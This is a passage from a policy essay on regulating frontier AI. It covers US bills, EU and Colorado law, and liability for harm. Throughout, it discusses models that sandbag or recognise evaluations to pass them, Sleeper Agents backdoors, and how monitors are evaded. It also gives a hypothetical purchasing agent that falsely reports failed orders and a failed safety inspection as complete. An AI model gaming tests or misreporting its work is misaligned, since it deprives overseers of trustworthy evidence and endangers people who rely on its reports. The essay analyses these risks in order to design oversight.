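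The case for a complete ban is therefore open to dispute at several points. But it still gives regulators good reason not to base a licence on behavioural tests alone, because such a licence would be least reliable for the most capable agents.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None has become law, and SAFE AI is still a discussion draft.

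| | FRONTIER (as revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | Not needed in advance, but the government can block a dangerous model | Needed before release | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
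| Federal safety standards | None that bind developers | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | Binding ones, set by the government |

In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory vetting and counts both CAISI and licensed private verifiers among the strongest options. SAFE AI has an advantage against deceptive models because its evaluators would test a model before the company uses it internally. MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so a company might avoid it by keeping a model in-house. The July 2026 version of FRONTIER requires large developers to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, but leaves the decision to them.

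That July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows in detail how a law might define "safe enough". Trahan has since revised it, and its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new bill. The July bill imposes most of its duties on developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and took in more than $50 million. A licensed verifier must also assess developers that spent at least $10 billion and took in more than $5 billion. The verifier examines whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, counting the probability and size of each.

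Suppose the pathogen model would bring $3 billion in benefits and that, if it is dangerous, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone uses it to cause $500 billion in harm. With a test that no model recognises, a pass left a 3.4% chance that the model was dangerous. The expected harm is then $1.7 billion (0.034 × 0.1 × $500 billion), and the model qualifies. If dangerous models recognise 80% of tests, the chance after a pass is 8.8%, the expected harm is $4.4 billion, and the model doesn't qualify. The score of 27 is the same in both cases, so a verifier can't apply the definition without estimating how often models recognise the test. The definition also allows a larger risk when the expected benefit is larger. At $5 billion in benefits the model would qualify either way, which gives developers a reason to estimate benefits generously.

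The July bill gives verifiers some reason to take sandbagging seriously. The regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It must also revoke the licence if advances in technology make the verifier's methods obsolete. A regulator could apply this ground to a verifier whose tests the newest models reliably recognise.

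The bill also improves on California's incident rules by counting theft of a model's weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It keeps California's clause on models that deceive their developers, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted was missing from an earlier draft in June. A weaker provision allows the regulator only to raise the thresholds for computing power and spending, although cheaper training would be a reason to lower them.

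Instead of relying on a single definition, regulators could use standards that tighten as models become more dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, modelled on American categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. Regulators would then not have to weigh benefits against catastrophes for every release. However, the developer of a model that sandbags, or hides its abilities during testing, would place it at too low a level. Laboratories avoid this problem because they know which virus they are handling. A safer rule would assign the level based on training resources and the abilities of comparable models, and let the developer argue for a lower one.

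All three bills would let the government stop a dangerous model. SAFE AI's emergency power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words, quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A model that behaves well in front of officials gives them little evidence of immediate danger, so they would probably use this power after an incident or a tip from an insider. An order to stop works only if the company can carry it out. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

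Timing is SAFE AI's main weakness. The emergency power would apply almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators would start in mid-2028. The July version of FRONTIER was quicker, with regulations due after 180 days and published frameworks and yearly audits after a year. A compromise would require developers to keep test transcripts and give the government access from the first day, since neither duty has to wait for detailed standards.

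State law has been the other obstacle. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but their draft would have overridden state AI laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the July version of FRONTIER would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three current bills would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. If the federal test were weak, a state could therefore still require a better one.

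### Limits on the pace of development

Approval rules apply to one model at a time. Some proposals would instead slow the development of successive models, mainly because companies now use their models to build the next ones. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had more than 1,300 signatures by the time the Office of Representative Whitesides cited it in support of a bill that would have CAISI track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves.

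Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

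The wait would give evaluators time to correct a mistaken belief about one model before it carries over to the next. But extra time helps only if they use it to gather different kinds of evidence, because repeating similar tests for another two months would add little. Someone also has to decide whether the new model is "much stronger", and a model that sandbags could look like a modest improvement and avoid the wait.

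OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. Testers record the probability the model gives to each actual next word in a text. If the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32, their geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely words.

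Sandbagging is probably harder on a perplexity test than on 100 questions about pathogens, because ordinary text gives a model few hints that anything depends on its performance. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Cohen and colleagues worry most about agents trained by reward, so if they are right, that push would be unwelcome.

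SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills that addresses the pace of development. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be more reliable than limits on capabilities if models are deceptive, since officials can count chips without testing the model. They are also cruder, because a company can make a more capable model with the same chips. CAISI could rely mainly on input limits and use measurements of capabilities to justify tightening them, but not relaxing them.

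David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is fair when a leading company drafts the law, and Anthropic's leaked bill shows why, although critics of that bill objected that it was too weak. Capture usually works through compliance costs that only large companies can afford. FRONTIER's July thresholds limit this by applying the verifiers' assessments only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion. Capture through the standards themselves is harder to prevent, because the companies employ most of the people who know how to write them.

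In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend mostly on human and organisational change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence. For the pathogen model, this would mean having DNA suppliers screen their orders, watching for outbreaks and preparing vaccines. These measures work even if the developer, the evaluator and the regulator all believed the 27. They would also protect against models outside the reach of American law. They help less against an agent that sabotages safety research inside a company, because outside defences would not act until much later. Resilience is therefore a good reason to rely less on approval, but it can't fully replace it.

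### Red lines across borders

The scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety set their 2024 red lines at a meeting in Beijing, and put the onus on developers to show that their systems would not cross them. The line on deception is hard to enforce, because a system that consistently misleads its designers and regulators about its dangers would also mislead them about whether it had crossed the line. Governments could instead agree on a measurable limit. For example, they might treat a model as over the line if its score on a dangerous skill rises by more than ten points when testers remove the signs of a test. The pathogen model would far exceed that limit. Countries would have to run comparable tests to apply such a rule, and the shared standards that the UN advisory board called for in its brief on deception could help them do so.

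China could build on its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, official guidance published in September 2025 that treats loss of human control as a risk and makes preventing it a guiding principle. This framework, the scientists' statement and the UN brief create no inspectors or penalties. In a modest first agreement, countries could exchange test methods and miss rates, which would reveal less about their models than the test results would.

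### Training models to deceive on purpose

Strict rules against deceptive models could also restrict researchers who create them for study. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it could teach the models to hide it better. Evaluators also need deceptive models to measure how often a test misses a hidden skill. The developer of the pathogen model, for example, trained a copy of it to sandbag for this purpose.

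Rules on frontier models would often apply to a copy that researchers have trained to be untrustworthy. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the computing power used for the original training counts towards the threshold, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is also a frontier model. The 2024 red line, read literally, would forbid any copy that consistently fooled its designers. A licensing law that required proof of safety before internal use would make researchers prove that the copy was trustworthy, even though they had trained it not to be.

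Existing laws and bills partly exempt research and evaluation. The EU AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under FRONTIER's July version, a developer that gives a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. The bill's deception clause, like California's, also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. That seems right, since someone could steal a deceptive model from a research server.

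An exemption seems necessary, but a general one for "research" would be too broad because companies could call most of their pre-launch work research. The law could exempt small models outright. For copies of frontier models, researchers could notify the regulator, keep the copy off the internet and away from the company's other work, and delete it when the experiment ends. They would also have to keep its transcripts out of later training data, because these show in detail how a model passed a test it should have failed.

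## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

Researchers who train a deceptive copy of a model can keep it offline and delete it afterwards. But once a developer sells a model, other companies also decide what it may do and who monitors it. For example, a pump manufacturer might order parts from suppliers through an AI purchasing agent that a software firm built on a frontier model. The developer runs the model on its own servers. The software firm and the manufacturer are both deployers, but they control different things.

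### Who can do what

| Power | Model developer | Software firm that builds the agent | Manufacturer that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the training | Yes | Only by fine-tuning, if the developer offers it | Rarely |
| Test before release | The model, with and without safeguards | The agent, before selling it | The agent, in a trial run |
| See the reasoning | All of it | Often only a summary | Whatever the product displays |
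| Set permissions | General limits on use | Which tools the agent can operate | Accounts, spending limits and approvals |
| Watch it at work | Traffic from all customers, where contracts allow | Its own customers' sessions, where contracts allow | Its own orders, and whether the parts arrive |
| Stop it | For everyone | For its own customers | For itself |
| Tell those affected | Its direct customers | The companies that bought the agent | Its staff and suppliers |

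The developer has the most power before release, while the manufacturer learns the most about what happens afterwards. The developer still has some control over a model that runs on its own servers, because it can add hidden instructions to each request and filter inputs and outputs. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* explains that motivated users can sometimes get around both measures.

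A duty should go to a company that has the power to carry it out and the information to do it well. If one company has the power and another has the information, the second should have to share it with the first. So the developer should train the model to report failures honestly, test whether it does, and warn customers about what it finds. The software firm should test the whole agent and give it no more access than the job needs. The manufacturer should set spending limits, check results and report what goes wrong.

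### A failed order

On Monday the agent tries to order 400 seals. The supplier's system rejects the order because the manufacturer has reached its credit limit. The agent tells the purchasing manager that the seals will arrive on Thursday, and on Friday the production line stops.

One false report could be a mistake. It looks more like deception if it is part of a pattern, which could arise if training rewarded the model for reporting finished tasks. Suppose the manufacturer places 1,000 orders a month, 30 of them fail, and the agent conceals a tenth of the failures. Staff may well attribute three false reports a month to glitches. If 500 companies use the model in the same way, the total is 1,500 a month. The developer could find the pattern in its traffic, where a supplier's rejection comes just before a report of success, but only if it knows to look, and some contracts bar it from keeping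 the traffic. Reports from customers would give it a reason to look.

The manufacturer can catch these failures without understanding their cause. Spot checks would work poorly, since a manager who checks a random 5% of orders has only about a 14% chance of finding any of the month's three failures (1 − 0.95³). Software that matched every order against the supplier's own confirmation would find all three, as long as the agent couldn't write to the confirmation records. The software firm could have built in this check by showing the manager the supplier's reply instead of the agent's account of it. Doing so would have cost little and protected every customer, so the firm probably bears the most responsibility. The developer shares it if it never tested how the model reports failed tasks, or if it tested this and didn't disclose the results.

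Responsibility shifts toward the manufacturer if it has altered the model. Suppose it had the model fine-tuned on its own purchasing records, in which staff had marked orders as complete too early. The companies can measure the effect by running both versions on 200 staged failures. If the original conceals 20 failures and the altered version conceals 90, the alteration accounts for the extra 70, and the developer should have found the other 20. This comparison requires the original version, which the developer may have retired, so developers should have to keep old versions available for investigations.

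If the agent instead came with a safeguard that made the manager enter the supplier's reference number before closing an order, and the manufacturer switched it off, the manufacturer took on the job of catching the failures the safeguard would have caught. But the safeguard took two minutes an order, or 33 hours a month, to catch three failures, so the software firm could have guessed that customers would switch it off.

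If the manufacturer ignored a warning, most of the responsibility moves to the manufacturer, provided that the warning was good enough to act on. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't meet that standard. A useful warning would include the model version, an estimate of how often it conceals failed orders and a recommendation to match orders against confirmations. The warning also has to reach the manufacturer. The developer may not know the software firm's customers, so it may have to rely on the firm to forward the warning. Even a good warning should not excuse a developer that could easily have fixed the model for everyone.

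### What only the developer can do

In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Duan and colleagues propose three duties for developers, who see deceptive behaviour first and have the most power to intervene. The paper draws on a one-day workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 with 26 participants from universities, industry, civil society and policymaking.

Developers should keep the model's conduct open to monitoring during training. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, so Duan and colleagues want developers to check, before and after training, how well a monitor catches examples of deception not used in training. They cite research in which the computing for such experiments cost about $250 a run. A frontier developer would pay more, particularly for engineers' time, but probably very little compared with the cost of training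 the model. Duan and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. Competition rewards capability over openness to monitoring, and research on how much training pressure is too much is still immature.

Developers should also test for evaluation gaming. They would first check whether the model can game a test, for instance by instructing it to underperform. If it can, they would monitor its reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and use activation steering to suppress that suspicion. In an experiment that Duan and colleagues cite, steering cut test-aware behaviour from 33% to 10% with only 16 handwritten pairs of prompts and no retraining. Monitoring is less dependable, because models that knew a monitor was reading their reasoning could still underperform unnoticed 16% to 36% of the time. Steering may also stop working as models become more capable.

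The most demanding proposal is to withhold a model from both internal use and public release if it could plausibly cause severe harm and can evade the safeguards meant to contain it. Duan and colleagues argue that safeguards in use are the last defence if training and testing have both failed, and that no current training method guarantees a well-behaved model. Testing is expensive because engineers have to design it around the safeguards the company will use. Monitoring at scale is also expensive and can make a product less usable. They concede that present methods sometimes fail and that commercial pressure against a pause is strong unless regulation requires one. They set no numerical threshold for evasion because the right figure depends on the test and the safeguards, so a regulator that adopted the proposal would have to choose one.

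This duty wouldn't have kept the purchasing agent's model off the market just because it conceals orders for seals. The duties on training and testing would still apply to the model.

Some critics object that only rich companies can afford such requirements, which would concentrate power. Duan and colleagues accept this tension, and propose that duties grow with a model's capabilities and risks and that smaller developers get free, shared testing tools. Other critics blame bad management and competition more than the models. Duan and colleagues reply that companies need both better incentives and technical safeguards. This is reasonable, but their own account of commercial pressure suggests that developers will not voluntarily hold back a profitable model for long.

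### The European division

Under the EU AI Act, the developer in this chain is the provider of a general-purpose model, the software firm is the provider of an AI system, and only the manufacturer is a "deployer". Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including a duty to give firms that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If the model poses systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

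Most of the Act's duties on system providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in certain products. An agent that buys seals normally isn't high-risk. In that case, the manufacturer has almost no duties under the Act except to support its staff's AI literacy, and it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

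Suppose the manufacturer's personnel department adapts the same agent to sort job applications. The agent fails to open 40 of them and marks those applicants "unsuitable". This use is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, sets out the provider's duties for such a system. The provider must test the system before release against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. Its instructions must cover the system's accuracy and any "known or foreseeable" circumstances that could create risks. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform deployers.

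The manufacturer is now the provider. Under the Act, a company becomes the provider when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The manufacturer must therefore test and document the agent for use in hiring.

The software firm must normally help the manufacturer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the firm doesn't have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale might be enough to exempt the firm, and the manufacturer would then have to test a system whose inner workings it can barely examine.

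A different rule covers changes to the model itself. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects a model's honesty. Fine-tuning on purchasing records would use a tiny fraction of the threshold, yet in the example it made the model conceal failures four and a half times as often.

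None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for deployers' duties. Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules for years, depending largely on whether a new version of its underlying model counts as a significant change.

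Supervision follows the same divisions. If one company makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office generally supervises both. If different companies make them, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the system. The two regulators would then have to share information to understand why the agent misled someone.

### Human oversight and records

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that these people can interpret its output, override it and halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

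A personnel manager who can stop an AI agent or override its verdicts still needs a way to know when to do so. If the agent lists 40 applicants as unsuitable without reading their applications, the manager can't tell this from the screen. Oversight of a misleading system requires information that the system doesn't write, such as the file server's count of opened documents. The Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, which arguably covers this, but technical standards should state it explicitly.

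High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A log showing that the agent received an error message and then marked the applicant unsuitable would establish what happened, though perhaps not why. The Act does not specifically require logs to include the model's reasoning. If an applicant complains after seven months, the company may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

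### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. Like the European high-risk rules, it covers the job applications but not the seals.

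| | EU AI Act, for hiring systems | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| Testing before use | Required of the provider | Not required |
| Information for deployers | Accuracy, and known or foreseeable risks | Known limitations and harmful uses, instructions, and notice of material updates |
| Human oversight | Trained people who can override or stop the system | Review of an adverse decision, if the person asks |
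| Records | Logs for at least six months | Records that demonstrate compliance, for at least three years |
| Reports of problems by deployers | To the provider and the authorities | Not required |

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists the duty of care to avoid discrimination, risk management programmes and impact assessments among the requirements the legislature removed. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that developers also no longer have to disclose discrimination risks to deployers and the attorney general within 90 days of discovering them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new law's scope and liability rules may lead companies to adopt some of the dropped measures anyway.

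Colorado's law is in one respect better suited to misleading systems than the European one. Its definition of human review requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence and not to "default to the system output", so someone would have to look at the 40 applicants' files. But the law requires this review only after a rejection, at the applicant's request, and "to the extent commercially reasonable".

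The manufacturer's duties are also lighter in Colorado. Changing the agent's purpose could make the manufacturer a developer, but the law appears to exempt companies that develop a system only for internal use. It would still have a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the system. The software firm wouldn't have to give the manufacturer documents about hiring, because the firm never marketed, configured or contracted for that use. Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to test the agent for its new use, as Europe's rules do.

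Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature allotted the state's law department $46,190 for the 2026-27 budget year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Warnings, reports and contracts

Colorado developers must notify deployers of material updates and changed limitations within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that they have been published. Developers have to pass on only "known" limitations, which is a weakness because a developer misled by its own model does not know of any. The European phrase "known or foreseeable" covers more, because developers can now foresee that an agent may misreport its failures, even if their own tests went well.

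European law also requires deployers to report problems back up the supply chain. If a deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the others, including the authorities. But the provider of the system may not have developed the underlying model, and these rules don't require it to forward the report to the developer, who may be the only one able to see that the same fault has occurred at 500 customers. Lawmakers could require each company to forward reports of misleading behaviour within five working days. In a chain of three companies, the report would then reach the developer within ten working days, and the developer could warn everyone else.

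Contracts can fill such gaps or make them worse. A developer with strong bargaining power can make customers responsible for verifying every output, even though they can't see the model's training or most of its reasoning. The EU Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to specify in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. The July regulation made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended Act, also provides for free template contract terms from the AI Office, which companies may choose to use.

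Colorado voids contract clauses that shift liability for a developer's or deployer's own part in unlawful discrimination, except when the system is used in a way the developer never intended. It leaves most other commercial terms alone, so a clause making the manufacturer bear the cost of the idle production line could still stand, subject to the general law on compensation. A sensible test for such clauses is whether the company taking on the risk can reduce it. The manufacturer can do so by matching orders against confirmations, but it can't retrain the model.

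### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can run the model on their own machines. The developer can't monitor those copies or switch them off. If the developer discovers that the model conceals failed orders, it can publish a warning and a corrected version, but it may not know who is still running the old version.

Holding back a model that can evade its safeguards depends on someone monitoring it in use and being able to intervene. Open release leaves this to deployers, many of whom lack the technical ability. Duan and colleagues call this an unresolved tension in their proposals. A company that hosts open models for others could do part of this work, since it can monitor its own servers and stop the model there.

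In return, deployers of an open model can read all of its reasoning, examine its internal computations and keep the original version for comparison after altering it. A bank with its own AI researchers might detect deception more easily in an open model than in one it reaches only through a developer's servers, but the pump manufacturer probably couldn't.

The law fits open-weight models awkwardly. The EU exempts developers of open-source models from the duty to inform firms that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. But its rule on written agreements exempts open-source tools and components "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, that rule requires a developer to have an agreement with every firm that builds a high-risk system on its model, including firms it has never heard of. Standard terms published with the weights may be the only practical answer. In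 Colorado, a company that supplies a component doesn't count as a developer if the component is built into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. The developer of an open-weight model will often lack that knowledge and so have no duties there, which gives it a reason not to ask what people use the model for.

Because the developer can do so little after publication, it should do more beforehand. It should assume that users will remove safeguards and fine-tune the model, so it should test versions altered in those ways. It could also offer the model on its own servers for a few months and publish the weights only if monitored use turned up no serious deception. This trial would probably expose a model that conceals a tenth of failed orders, since customers would notice the missing parts, but not one that behaved well until nobody could recall it. Good behaviour during the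 trial is therefore not enough to justify publishing the weights of a model that might be able to help someone make a pathogen.

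## Who pays when a misleading system causes harm

Some harm will occur however well a law divides duties between companies, and somebody has to bear the cost. Suppose the pump manufacturer also lets its purchasing agent book safety inspections of its presses. One booking fails, but the agent reports that the inspection took place. A worn guard then gives way and crushes a visiting electrician's hand. The developer's tests had not revealed this false reporting, because the model reported failures honestly whenever it recognised a test. The electrician could sue the manufacturer, the software firm that built the agent, the developer, or all three.

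### Four routes to compensation

The most general claim is negligence, which requires the victim to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. California's version, as quoted in a California Legislature analysis, makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The electrician's case against the manufacturer is fairly simple, because the manufacturer could have checked the agent's report against the inspection firm's own records. To win against the developer, the electrician must show that a reasonable developer would have tested more thoroughly, but the developer can point to clean test results.

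The better a model conceals a flaw, the weaker the negligence claim against its developer, because causation becomes harder to prove. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped a standard honesty test. If that test catches the flaw 70% of the time, the electrician can show that careful testing would probably have prevented the injury. But if the model detects 80% of tests and behaves well in them, the test would have caught the flaw only 14% of the time (0.2 × 70%). The developer can then truthfully argue that its carelessness probably made no difference.

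Under product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but usually doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. This differs less from negligence in the United States, where many courts judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and expect the victim to describe a reasonable alternative that would have been safer. Courts there also haven't settled whether software counts as a product. If the model hid its behaviour, the victim's expert has to demonstrate a defect in a system that behaves well whenever an expert examines it. The expert would need logs from real use, or a comparison of the model's behaviour with and without the cues that suggest a test.

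Strict liability in its purest form doesn't require a defect either. Courts have long applied it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where the victim has to prove only that the activity caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill that would apply the same approach to catastrophic harm from frontier AI models. A developer's liability would not depend on what it knew, and concealment would matter only if it made the harm harder to trace to the model. After an outbreak, victims would still have to show that the attacker got real help from this model and not from another one or a textbook. The bill would not cover the electrician's crushed hand, because it applies only to catastrophic harm. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026), republished from The Conversation, argues more generally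 that the companies seeking the revenue should carry the risk.

The last route treats the agent somewhat like an employee. Employers generally pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they hired and supervised them carefully. The electrician would have to prove that a human clerk who made the same false report would have been at fault, and that the agent was doing the manufacturer's work at the time. Both are easy to prove here, and the manufacturer's ignorance is no defence.

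But employers don't normally pay for what an employee does purely for private ends, which lawyers call a "frolic". A company might argue that a model which covertly pursued its own goal was on a frolic. If courts accepted that, it would be hardest to hold anyone liable for the most alarming kind of deception. They have a good reason to reject the argument, because a victim can at least sue a human employee, whereas a model owns nothing that could be used to pay damages.

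### Harm without intent

Some legal claims depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires that a person knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The agent's report misled the manufacturer, but nobody at the software firm or the developer knew about it, and researchers disagree about whether a model can know such things in the relevant sense. If courts insist on intent and find none, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with AI.

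Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the people and organisations behind a program should answer for it, and that the law already has two ways to make them do so. It can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can disregard intentions and hold whoever designs, maintains or uses the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Where the law holds a human to a higher standard, they argue, the same standard should apply when a program does the job. For example, a firm that manages clients' money through an AI program would still owe those clients the highest standard of care.

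Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some understanding of the statements' threatening effect. Without such a rule, people might censor themselves for fear of a mistaken prosecution. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of prosecution. A developer has both, however, and might respond to wide liability by making its models refuse to answer useful questions. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that listeners have a right to receive information, but point out that American law doesn't excuse a malicious libel just because some people would have liked to read it.

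One proposal compares a chatbot that falsely accuses a real person of crimes to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model doesn't research a subject before it answers. Under this proposal, the company that trained the base model, the one that fine-tuned it and the one that offers it to the public each owe a duty that fits their role, and a warning doesn't excuse a careless design. An objective standard such as negligence doesn't guarantee compensation, however. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

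In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose sometimes treating an AI's own conduct as intentional, without making AI systems legal persons. They draw on experiments in which agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and they suggest factors for deciding when a given legal doctrine should count such conduct as intended. Their approach could matter where intent raises the damages. In copyright law, for example, wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work.

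If liability for deception required proof that the model intended to deceive, the result would depend on evidence about models' goals, and Summerfield and colleagues have criticised research on scheming for relying on striking anecdotes. An objective standard is the better choice for now because it works whether or not models have goals. It should still treat a developer that knowingly sold a deceptive model more severely than one that was merely careless. Courts can do this by reserving punitive damages for companies whose own staff knew the model was deceptive.

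### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the background, including cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm. The law would also make it harder to liken a scheming agent to an employee acting outside the scope of the job.

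The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. So the developer can't argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the false report from a model that had passed every honesty test. In a case of concealment, those two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, and courts will have to distinguish between them.

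In Washington, liability has become an alternative to regulation. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) describes how the administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflict over who will pay. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. One difficulty is again intent, because the main federal hacking statute covers people who intentionally break into a computer. Hugging Face would have trouble showing that anyone at OpenAI intended its agents to break in.

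Members of Congress have drafted several answers:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
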